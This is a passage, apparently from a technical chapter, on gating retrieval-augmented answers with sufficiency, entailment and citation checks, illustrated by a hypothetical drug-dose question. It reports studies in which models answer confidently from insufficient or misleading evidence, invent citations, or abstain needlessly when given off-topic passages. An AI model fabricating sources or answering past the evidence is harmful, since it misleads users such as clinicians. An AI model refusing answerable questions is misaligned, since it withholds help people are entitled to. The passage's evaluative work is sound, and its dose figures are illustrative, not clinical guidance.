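The first page of the leaflet made the model confident in 40 mg because the page names the right drug and gives a dose, but it does not give the dose for this patient. A *sufficiency* check tests whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. It uses only the question and the text, not the candidate answer, so the model's confidence in 40 mg does not affect the result.

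### Sufficiency, relevance and truth

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context, the text that accompanies a question in the model's input, sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. They also describe sufficient context less formally, as context with all the information needed for a definitive answer, and they count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient.

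The two wordings can lead to different judgments about the leaflet page. Under a loose reading of the formal definition, the page might count as sufficient, because a dose of 40 mg is an answer of the right kind. A gate needs the stricter reading given by the informal description. Under that reading the page is insufficient, because it refers readers to section 4.2 for severe kidney disease and so can't be used to determine this patient's limit.

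Sufficiency differs from both relevance and truth:

| Retrieved text | Relevant | True | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet for another drug | No | Yes | No |
| The first page of the right leaflet | Yes | Yes | No |
| The first page and section 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same two, with 20 mg misprinted as 200 mg | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row follows from the definition. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, because a deployed system has no correct answer to compare it with.

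Search programs rank text by relevance and always return their best matches, even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that relevance is a weak indicator of sufficiency. It measured relevance by counting how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. On a standard set of reading questions, this count ranked a question that the passage answered above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time. When the second question was written about the same passage but couldn't be answered from it, the figure fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

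Sufficient context also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With both parts of the leaflet in its input, the model could still fail to use section 4.2 and answer 40 mg. The context would pass the sufficiency check, and only a check of the individual statements in the answer could catch the mistake.

### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge sufficiency. They prompted it to list the questions that must be answered first, including any about assumptions in the original question, and to answer each from the text. The model then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. For the nurse's question, the list should include "Does severe kidney disease change the limit?", which the first page doesn't answer.

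On 115 questions and contexts that people had labelled by hand, this rater matched 93% of the labels with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. The published precision and recall imply that, with the example, the rater wrongly rejected about four sufficient contexts and wrongly accepted about four of the 53 insufficient ones. Searching the context for the known correct answer matched 81% of the labels, but a gate could not use that method because it would not have the correct answer.

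The 93% figure comes from a small test, and similar raters have done worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues built pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts from six datasets and measured how often a rater scored the sufficient one higher. A frontier model asked for a sufficiency rating managed 78.4%, where chance is 50%. Their own scorer, RINSE, reached 83.7% with much smaller models. It adds up three scores, one for each way in which they found that evidence falls short:

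- The text covers only part of the question.
- The text is on topic but offers no answer.
- The answer depends on several passages that must be read together.

RINSE was less accurate on some datasets, with a low of 68.4%. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question, less time than any of the twelve tested models needed to write a short answer.

### What models do when the context falls short

A sufficiency check would be unnecessary if models reliably noticed the gap and declined to answer. The models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 often did not. These are their results on the hand-labelled questions:

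| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Retrieved text also made the models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

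These models are out of date, but Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. They told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how today's leading systems behave.

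Other studies found that models were too cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no context and a different instruction. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that when a search missed the relevant document, the model declined to answer because the document was absent, and accuracy fell below the same model's accuracy without any documents.

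A plausible explanation for the difference is how close the text comes to an answer. Off-topic passages contain nothing to copy, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient contexts contained part of the evidence. The leaflet page resembles those contexts because it gives a dose for the right drug. These three studies did not isolate this factor, and they also used different models and instructions.

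### Joining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues advise against the simplest gate, which abstains whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, because leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases on larger sets of questions. Some of these correct answers came from training alone, and others combined one link from the text with information learned in training. Still others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or mistakes by the rater.

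Their alternative combines the rater's verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was correct. For hosted models, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression, trained on marked answers, then weighs the two signals. In outline,

score = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

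where sufficiency is 1 or 0, σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets a, b and c. The gate releases answers above a threshold.

Using sufficiency together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy among the released answers by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest gate setting on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need two documents. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy rose by more than 5% at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, a harder set, sufficiency had zero weight in the regression for Gemma, which answered so few questions correctly that sufficiency added no useful information to confidence.

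Adding the signals lets high confidence outweigh missing evidence. Suppose training gives a = −3, b = 4 and c = 1. The dose answer, with a confidence of 0.97 and insufficient context, scores 0.71. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 and sufficient context scores only 0.60. Any threshold low enough to release the second answer would also release the wrong dose. For questions like the nurse's, a developer might prefer to always require sufficient context, even though the gate would then withhold some correct answers.

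Joren and colleagues also trained models to abstain on their own, by replacing some of the answers in the training data with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and answered 74.8% incorrectly, up from 59.4%. Fine-tuning of any kind seems to have made the model more likely to answer, and the "I don't know" examples only partly offset that.

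### Asking what is missing

A yes-or-no verdict can be right for the wrong reason, and it gives the system nothing to act on. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, have a model name the missing information instead. Their method, Identify-then-Verify, works in four steps:

1. A small model considers the question and text five times and describes what information is missing, if any.
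2. The software converts the five descriptions into vectors that represent their meanings and picks the one most similar to the rest on average. If none is similar enough, it can treat the context as insufficient.
3. A stronger model searches the text for the information in the chosen description.
4. If the information is there, the context counts as sufficient. If not, it counts as insufficient.

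The third step, a search, is needed because models can flag information as missing when it is not. One text stated that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to their tour. When the question was how much the band earned from the tour, the model classified the text as sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. Across datasets, the search step corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the first two steps.

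For the nurse's question, the five descriptions would probably converge on "the maximum dose in severe kidney disease". The stronger model would not find that dose on the first page, so the gate would block the answer. The description could also serve as a new search query to retrieve section 4.2.

Jain and Garimella compared their method with Joren and colleagues' rater prompt, run on GPT-4o. They first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without any text. The table gives the share of contexts that each method classified correctly.

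| Questions | Rater | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue, with unanswerable variants | 59.5% | 72.1% |
| BBC news | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| Reddit posts | 59.5% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The method did worse on the last two sets because it accepted reasonable inferences, while those sets count a text as sufficient only if it contains the exact answer. In one case, a text named companies that operate trains in Victoria, Australia. The method inferred that they own the railway lines, but the label was "insufficient". After Jain and Garimella changed the prompt to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval.

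They made this change after seeing the first results. The FaithEval contexts also all lack the information needed to answer their questions, so a method that rejected every context would score 100%. The experiment does not measure how many sufficient contexts the strict version would reject. For drug doses, the strict version looks safer, since a lenient one could reason that a kidney patient is an adult and accept the page.

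Some systems use more than two verdicts. The prompt in *MARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about documents, has a middle category for text with relevant content but missing details, and a second prompt uses the missing details to guide the next search. *CLADE* (2026) studies passages that narrow the answer without settling it. For example, a leaflet might state only that kidney patients need less than the usual 40 mg. A binary rater would have to label that insufficient, even though it is enough to reject the candidate answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the text covers only in part, where a system should answer one part and abstain on another. If the nurse had also asked for the usual adult limit, blocking the whole reply would withhold a figure that the page supports.

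### Gates placed before generation

A sufficiency check doesn't need a candidate answer, so it can run before the model writes one. *Evidence-Gated Scientific QA with Explicit Abstention and Page-Level Provenance* describes Pororoca, a system for scientific questions that checks the evidence first. A deterministic rule compares the evidence score with a threshold. If the score passes, the system lets the model generate an answer and attaches the document and page that support it. Otherwise, it abstains. The same score always leads to the same decision, so an auditor can trace why the system answered. But the rule is only as good as the score, and the leaflet page would pass easily if the score measured relevance.

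A gate that checks the evidence before the model answers avoids generating answers that it would have blocked. It also separates the evidence from what the model learned in training. Chen and colleagues tested this with questions about invented news stories, which no model could have learned in training. Four methods that judged a generated answer ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 50% to 52% of the time. RINSE, which doesn't use a generated answer, did so 77% of the time.

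Şenol's *Chain-of-Self-Questioning* also decides before answering, but without documents. The model scores its confidence in each fact the question requires from 0 to 1, and the gate compares the mean score with a threshold. The answer step then receives only the facts the model accepted.

A mean can hide one doubtful fact among many certain ones. Suppose the model lists four facts for the dose question, scoring three of them at 1 and "the adult limit also applies in severe kidney disease" at 0.3. The mean is 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.9 the model abstains. If it adds four more facts about the drug, each scored at 1, the mean rises to 0.91 and the model answers. Şenol tested two variants that address this. One averages only the facts that the model labels critical, and the other also requires every critical fact to score at least 0.4. Neither helps if the model never lists the doubtful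 fact or gives a false one a high score.

The three versions performed about equally well on TruthfulQA. At a threshold of 0.9, they gave wrong answers to between 8.9% and 9.2% of the questions. Lowering the basic version's threshold to 0.5 raised coverage from 87.6% to 94.5% and the share of wrong answers from 8.9% to 10.9%. On a separate set of 300 factual questions without answer options, the basic version cut wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% and answered 83% of the questions.

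However, about 69% of the abstentions on TruthfulQA were on questions that the same model had answered correctly when it had to choose an option. The test also may not have measured real differences in knowledge between models, since systems as different as Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5 both scored about 89% without the gate.

### Answers that need two documents

Suppose section 4.2 reads, "In severe kidney disease, halve the adult maximum." This patient's limit can be worked out only by combining that sentence with the first page. Joren and colleagues count such a combination as sufficient if the text supplies every fact needed to connect the pieces. In their example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context is sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

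A check that grades passages one at a time would reject both halves of the dose answer. Joren and colleagues' selective method has this weakness with long contexts. To save computation, it runs a smaller rater on chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts the context only if at least one chunk is sufficient by itself. Questions that require combining facts are hard even when a rater reads everything together. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts, the GPT-4o rater was right only 59.5% of the time.

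### False premises and conflicting sources

A nurse might ask, "Why does this drug need no dose reduction in severe kidney disease?" when Section 4.2 shows that it does need one. The context is insufficient for the question as asked, because the question's premise is false, but it contains the correction the nurse needs. A plain abstention would withhold that correction. Joren and colleagues excluded false-premise questions from their main analysis, so their results don't show how the rater handles them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) counts a reply that points out a false premise as an abstention. It also scores separately whether a model detects that information is missing and whether it then declines to answer, because a model can detect the gap and still answer.

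Adding a source can make a sufficient context insufficient if it conflicts with what is already there. Suppose one leaflet gives a limit of 20 mg for kidney patients and another gives 30 mg. Either leaflet would be sufficient alone, but together they are insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition unless the context also shows which applies, for example through a notice that the second leaflet has replaced the first. A rater that stops at the first answer it finds will miss the conflict. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu, who grade evidence in five levels and found that models answer too readily when sources conflict.

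### True passages about something else

The leaflet page is true but misleading, because its limit applies to other patients. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared true but misleading passages with false ones. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions came with a correct passage, a true passage about a different person, time or place, and a false passage. The last two pointed to the same wrong option, and one option was always "insufficient information". They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and, for each model, looked only at the questions it answered correctly without a passage.

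| Passages supplied | Share of answers that switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True, but about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

The third row suggests that retrieving section 4.2 would nearly always correct an error like the nurse's. The first row probably understates the danger of answering without that section, because these models could already answer correctly, which may not be true of the nurse's model.

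The models often missed the mismatch, although each passage named its own subject, date or place. When asked directly whether the true passage applied to the question, they correctly answered that it did not in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time when given that passage alone. Instructing them to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved these errors, mainly by increasing abstentions. The instruction also lowered accuracy, even when the correct passage was present. These results favour a separate sufficiency check over an instruction to the answering model, though a separate rater could miss the same mismatch.

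### Passages with a false answer

A false answer inserted into an otherwise good passage defeats the concept of sufficiency itself. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model saw the same question with five passages in up to four conditions:

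- **Supportive:** all five passages came from the question's own evidence, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three came from that evidence and two were closely related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five were closely related passages without the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage had its correct answer replaced by a false one, and the other four contained no answer.

Software could make a clean replacement for 532 of the questions. In one, it changed only the name of India's president in the sentence. In the last two conditions, Setiawan counted any reply other than an abstention as a failure.

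Five policies decided when to abstain. The first three were prompts: one that didn't mention abstaining, one that told the model to abstain if the context was insufficient, and one that also told it to reason first about whether the context was sufficient. The other two had the model answer again without documents. If the model was confident in this second answer, one policy abstained when it differed from the first, and the other abstained when an NLI model found that a passage contradicted it. The figures in the table are averages over models and datasets; those for missing evidence are calculated from the separate results.

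| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if insufficient | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with answer from memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| NLI check against memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

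With the plain instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but answered 41.6% of the questions when one passage contained a false answer. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false answer and only 3% were correct. Reasoning about sufficiency made little difference, and shouldn't be expected to, because the edited passage contains enough information to answer the question and even a perfect sufficiency rater would accept it.

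Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught more false passages but blocked many good answers. With supportive evidence, the first comparison rejected about half of the questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly, and the NLI version rejected 31%. Memory was a poor standard because, without documents, the models were right on only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition. When memory and a passage conflicted, the error was therefore often in the memory. The NLI version also failed when the memory and the edited passage shared a wrong answer.

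Setiawan audited 200 of the edits and judged 13% to be incoherent, such as one that replaced an empire with a brewery, but leaving these out did not change the pattern. The models were much more cautious on HotpotQA, possibly because a false name there tends to contradict the other facts in the chain.

If a misprint in section 4.2 gave the nurse's limit as 200 mg, neither the rater nor Identify-then-Verify would have a basis for flagging it. Setiawan suggests comparing several retrieved passages or running a second, independent search. Either could expose the misprint if the other source is not a copy of the same leaflet.

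## Whether the evidence supports what the answer says

A text *supports* a claim if it entails that claim. A sufficiency check does not take the answer as input, so a gate needs a separate check for whether the evidence supports the answer.

Sufficiency and support can combine in four ways:

| Retrieved text | Answer | Sufficient | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page and section 4.2 | "This patient can take up to 20 mg a day." | Yes | Yes |
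| First page and section 4.2 | "This patient can take up to 40 mg a day." | Yes | No |
| First page only | "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day. For severe kidney disease, see section 4.2." | No | Yes |
| First page only | "This patient can take up to 40 mg a day." | No | No |

In the third row, the page supports every statement, but the nurse still has no dose for her patient. This happens mainly when an answer avoids part of the question, since a text that entails a complete answer contains enough information to give one. Conflicting leaflets are an exception, because each supports its own figure but together they are insufficient to settle the dose.

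Being supported by the evidence is also different from being true. If the system retrieved only the first page and the model produced "20 mg" from its training, the answer would be right but unsupported, and a strict gate would block it.

### Shared words, cited sources and entailment

The test that takes the least compute counts the words that an answer shares with the text. Nearly every word of "Adults with severe kidney disease can take up to 40 mg a day" appears on the leaflet's first page, so this test accepts the wrong dose. It can also reject good answers. *CREDENCE* (2026) criticises overlap scores because they don't count paraphrases, such as "big" for "large", as matches.

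*Embeddings*, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector, deal better with paraphrase. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses them to score a claim c, given the question x and the retrieved documents d:

R(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all documents

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, and negative products count as zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the claim and the question. The leaflet's first page resembles the nurse's question and the wrong answer, so "40 mg" would probably score well here too. The filter uses only similarity to check new answers. A language model labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but only to set the threshold and measure the results.

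Requiring a cited source is stricter, because the answer must point to a document that a reader can open. But "40 mg a day (leaflet, page 1)" would pass, since the page exists and contains the figure. An entailment check is stricter still. Given the whole page, it should return "neutral", because the page doesn't establish the limit for this patient.

### Checking that a citation is real

Language models sometimes invent the sources they cite. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that an audit found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its benchmark for tools that detect such citations contains 2,526 bibliography entries. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, and the rest have faults such as an invented title or another paper's authors. The benchmark covers only whether an entry correctly describes a real publication,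 not whether that publication supports the sentence citing it.

Twelve language models judged the entries without looking anything up. This table converts some of the published rates into completeness and leak. The last column assumes that 2% of citations are false, a rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

| Model | Completeness | Leak | Share of flagged citations that are false |
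|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five out of six flagged citations would be genuine. A person has to check each flag, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate largely determines whether such a tool is usable.

Letting GPT-5.1 make up to five searches of publication databases per citation raised the share of false citations it caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the share of genuine ones it flagged from 41% to 48%. The model tended to reject a citation as soon as one database lacked it. Each database covers only part of the literature, so absence from several is better evidence. Without lookups, the model had to rely on memory, which worked poorly for new papers. It flagged 76% of the genuine ones from 2024 and 2025.

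### Splitting an answer into claims

Once a source is known to exist, checking whether it supports an answer usually takes four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims, each of which makes one statement and can be understood alone.
2. The system finds the passage that bears on each claim.
3. An NLI model or a language model decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral.
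4. A rule turns the separate verdicts into one decision.

The first step, splitting sentences into separate claims, is needed because a passage can support only half of a sentence. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that unsplit claims with several parts could pass when the evidence supported only some of those parts. *CREDENCE* notes that having a model repair its own splits can create new compound claims.

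Splitting an answer into claims that are too small can hide an error. "Adults with severe kidney disease can take up to 40 mg a day" might become "The patient has severe kidney disease" and "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day". The nurse's question establishes the first claim and the leaflet supports the second. The error was in combining them, so checking each claim separately misses it. An error can also be hidden if the splitter should replace "this patient" with a full description but writes only "an adult", which leaves out the kidney disease.

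Manual reviews suggest that most splits are sound. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them by hand changed the scores very little. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one factual error among 410 claims and another 13 claims that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text. But even a slight change of meaning, the most common fault in *VetScore*, could have serious results if, for example, a claim about dosage lost the words "severe kidney disease".

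### Matching each claim with its evidence

Even splitting a complex claim perfectly into smaller ones may not help verify it if the evidence isn't split to match. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, took 399 complex claims from rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 smaller ones. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each small claim. A language model then judged whether the original claims were true.

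Splitting improved the model's judgments significantly only when each small claim came with its own evidence sentences. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse, both here and on two other datasets. The improvement is a best case, because people had chosen the sentences and the model also received the correct verdict on each small claim. When a model predicted those verdicts, leaving a small claim undecided harmed the final judgment less than a confident wrong verdict did.

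An automatic gate has to choose the passages itself, and it can miss the important one simply because of a length limit. The detector in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) gives its NLI model at most 800 characters of the source so that the system can run on a laptop. If the source were a long leaflet, a model with that limit might never receive section 4.2.

Comparing a claim with one sentence at a time avoids the length limit but separates rules from their exceptions. The leaflet's first sentence, read alone, seems to entail 40 mg for this patient, and the reference to section 4.2 doesn't contradict that limit, so the claim passes. If section 4.2 says only to halve the adult maximum, no single sentence entails the correct dose of 20 mg, and the check could reject it.

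### Turning several verdicts into one

Suppose the system has only the first page and gives the nurse a longer answer, which a model splits into five claims. An NLI model assigns each a probability of entailment:

- The leaflet sets a daily limit for adults (0.98).
- That limit is 40 mg (0.97).
- The leaflet mentions severe kidney disease (0.96).
- It refers to section 4.2 for that condition (0.95).
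- An adult with severe kidney disease can take up to 40 mg a day (0.10).

The decision depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must score at least 0.5 | 4 of 5 do | Block |
| At least 80% of claims must score 0.5 or more | 80% | Release |
| The mean score must be at least 0.7 | 0.79 | Release |
| The weakest claim must score at least 0.5 | 0.10 | Block |

The first and last rules always agree if they use the same threshold, but the weakest claim's score also ranks answers as well as sorting them into two groups. The fraction and the mean have the same weakness as Şenol's average confidence, because four claims of little use to the nurse outweigh the only one that answers her question.

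Requiring support for every claim is safer but makes long answers more likely to fail. If the NLI model accepts 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with five claims passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims passes 36% of the time. A compromise is to require support only for claims marked as critical. For the nurse, that would be the claim about her patient's dose.

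### An audit of scientific claims

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. A language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions, typically two to four, and marks some as critical. An NLI model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. For each condition, the system keeps the highest entailment probability, E, and the highest contradiction probability, C, which may come from different sentences. It treats the condition as contradicted if C reaches a threshold, as supported if only E does, and as lacking evidence if neither does.

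The rule for combining the verdicts depends on the task. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a claim is refuted if any critical condition is contradicted and confirmed only if all of them are supported. Anything else counts as "not enough information". On PubMedQA, whose medical questions have the answers yes, no and maybe, one supported critical condition is enough for "yes" if none is contradicted. If all five claims about the drug are marked critical, the SciFact rule returns "not enough information" and the PubMedQA rule returns "yes".

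The gate then abstains if its confidence is too low. Confidence is the largest gap between E and C, in either direction, among the critical conditions. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose the largest gap so that one clear contradiction would produce a confident refutation. But four well-supported claims also produce high confidence when the fifth has no evidence, so this threshold would not stop the "yes" in the dose example. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe using the smallest gap as a more cautious alternative.

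The paper tested six language models, one at a time, for splitting the inputs. With no abstentions, accuracy on SciFact was about 40% for all of them. On PubMedQA, it ranged from 35% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for the much smaller Flan-T5-large. Reducing coverage to 80% lowered selective risk on SciFact from about 60% to 50%. On PubMedQA, the same reduction slightly raised the risk for every model; for Mistral Large, it rose from 62.5% to 66.3%. The paper's statement that abstention often halves the risk can therefore apply only at lower coverage.

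The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. Without splitting, accuracy on PubMedQA rose to 55% with both models, from 35% with GPT-5.2 and 37.5% with Mistral Large, while accuracy on SciFact hardly changed. The paper attributes the lower risk without splitting to earlier abstention, but that can't explain higher accuracy across all the questions. Splitting may reduce accuracy because each extra condition gives the NLI model another chance to report a false contradiction, and a single contradiction is enough to make the answer "no".

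Without the NLI audit, the system fell back on a fixed answer and scored 100% on SciFact. A fixed answer can be right every time only if every tested claim has the same label, in this case "not enough information". The system scored 0% when forced to give a definite verdict, which is consistent with this. The full system's 40% would then mean that it reported support or contradiction for about 60% of claims labelled as lacking evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that the 100% score reflects a fixed rule and not good reasoning. The main SciFact results should be read with similar caution, because a set with only one label can't be used to measure how well a system recognises supported claims.

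### Finding the unsupported words

Another approach labels the individual tokens of an answer instead of splitting it into claims. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, described a system of this kind called HaluGate in December 2025. The project reports these figures itself. HaluGate uses three small models in turn:

1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking. Requests for poems or help with code skip the other stages.
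2. A detector reads the source text, the question and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. The software joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a span.
3. An NLI model compares each span with the source. It drops the flag if the source entails the span, and otherwise marks the span as unverifiable or contradicted.

In the project's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres. The model answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall, and HaluGate flags both figures.

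The reported delay is 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, compared with two to five seconds for having GPT-4 judge the answer. Both totals are sums of the separate components' percentiles, which generally don't add up to the percentile of the whole, so they may not be measurements of the complete system. The delay grows with the length of the source. According to the same account, the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens and 365 with 16,000.

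According to the project's own figures, the detector misses nearly half of the unsupported material, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The NLI stage can remove false alarms but can't restore anything the detector missed. It could also remove a correct flag. For example, if the detector flagged only "40 mg" in the nurse's answer, the NLI model would receive a span that doesn't mention the patient and might label it entailed because the leaflet contains the same figure.

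HaluGate can block an answer, but the published configuration adds a warning to the response headers and sends the answer anyway. The user sees the warning only if the application displays it.

### When the source is wrong

vLLM treats the output of databases and other tools as the truth against which to check an answer. Any support check makes a similar assumption about its source. If section 4.2 contained the 200 mg misprint, even a flawless support check would release the dangerous dose and block the safe one.

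*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) measured this weakness in an engineering task. A small language model read a written requirement and proposed which quantity a sensor should measure and which direction should count as positive. A gate with fixed grammatical rules released the proposal only if the requirement and any facts the user supplied together entailed both choices. The model committed to a complete plan on 21 of the 22 unanswerable tasks it received, and the gate rejected all 21. When users' answers were correct, none of the 83 released plans was wrong, although a later test produced one wrong plan among 146.

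İşcan then tested the gate with incorrect answers from users. On 13 of 96 answerable tasks, the original requirement already settled both choices. On the rest, the gate released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 combinations of a task and a wrong answer, or 39%. It could reject a wrong answer only if the requirement independently restricted the fact in question. In some cases the requirement ruled out the user's choice, but the gate released the plan because its grammar did not recognise the wording.

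## Combining several checks into one decision

Each check misses some errors that another might catch, so many gates use more than one. Suppose the nurse's 40 mg answer scores 0.97 for token confidence, 1.0 for agreement across samples and 0.1 for support from the leaflet page. There are four main ways to turn such scores into one decision:

- An *average* gives 0.69, so a gate with a threshold of 0.6 releases the answer.
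- A *veto* blocks the answer if any check rejects it. With a threshold of 0.5 on every check, the support score blocks the dose.
- A *learned weighting* uses answers already marked right or wrong to set how much each score counts.
- A *cascade* runs a cheap check first and goes on to a costlier one only if the first result is unclear. If confidence comes first, 0.97 may be enough to release the dose before the support check runs.

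### Vetoes and majorities

Suppose again that there are 80 correct and 20 wrong candidates, and that each check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the checks are independent within each group, so that among the correct candidates, and likewise among the wrong ones, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another. The acceptance rates then multiply. With two checks, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the correct candidates and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the wrong ones pass both.

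| Rule | Correct released | Wrong released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Two checks, both must accept | 64.8 | 1.8 | 2.7% |
| Two checks, either may accept | 79.2 | 10.2 | 11.4% |
| Three checks, two must accept | 77.8 | 4.3 | 5.3% |
| Three checks, all must accept | 58.3 | 0.5 | 0.9% |

With pass/fail checks, each of these rules compares the average result with a different threshold. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a veto requires an average of 1 and a majority of three requires at least two thirds. The majority rule releases more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than a single check.

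These gains depend on the checks being independent. Suppose the second check accepts all 6 wrong answers that the first accepted, but still rejects a tenth of the correct ones. Together they release 70.8 answers, of which 8.5% are wrong, a higher selective risk than with the first check alone. Adding a check lowers selective risk only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

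Wrong answers get harder to catch with each added check, because those that remain have already passed the earlier ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check. In one calculation, half the candidate answers are correct, correct answers always pass, and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If answers must pass all five checks to be released and the checks are independent, 0.24% of released answers would be wrong. If the checks' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% would be wrong, about twenty times the share.

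Some errors may pass every check. Suppose 2 of the 20 wrong answers do, and each check independently accepts 4 of the other 18, so it still accepts 6 in total. Selective risk is 7.7% with one check, 4.3% with two and 3.6% with three. It then rises to 3.7% with four and 6.7% with ten, because each new check still rejects a tenth of the remaining correct answers but removes almost no more errors. Han shows that adding checks can raise selective risk even when a single check accepts correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. The note is theoretical and uses only synthetic data, so it doesn't establish how strongly real checks are correlated.

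### How far real checks overlap

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two models on the same 495 claims, each given with its evidence. People had labelled 198 of the claims as unsupported. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. This table is calculated from the paper's counts.

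| Rule | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
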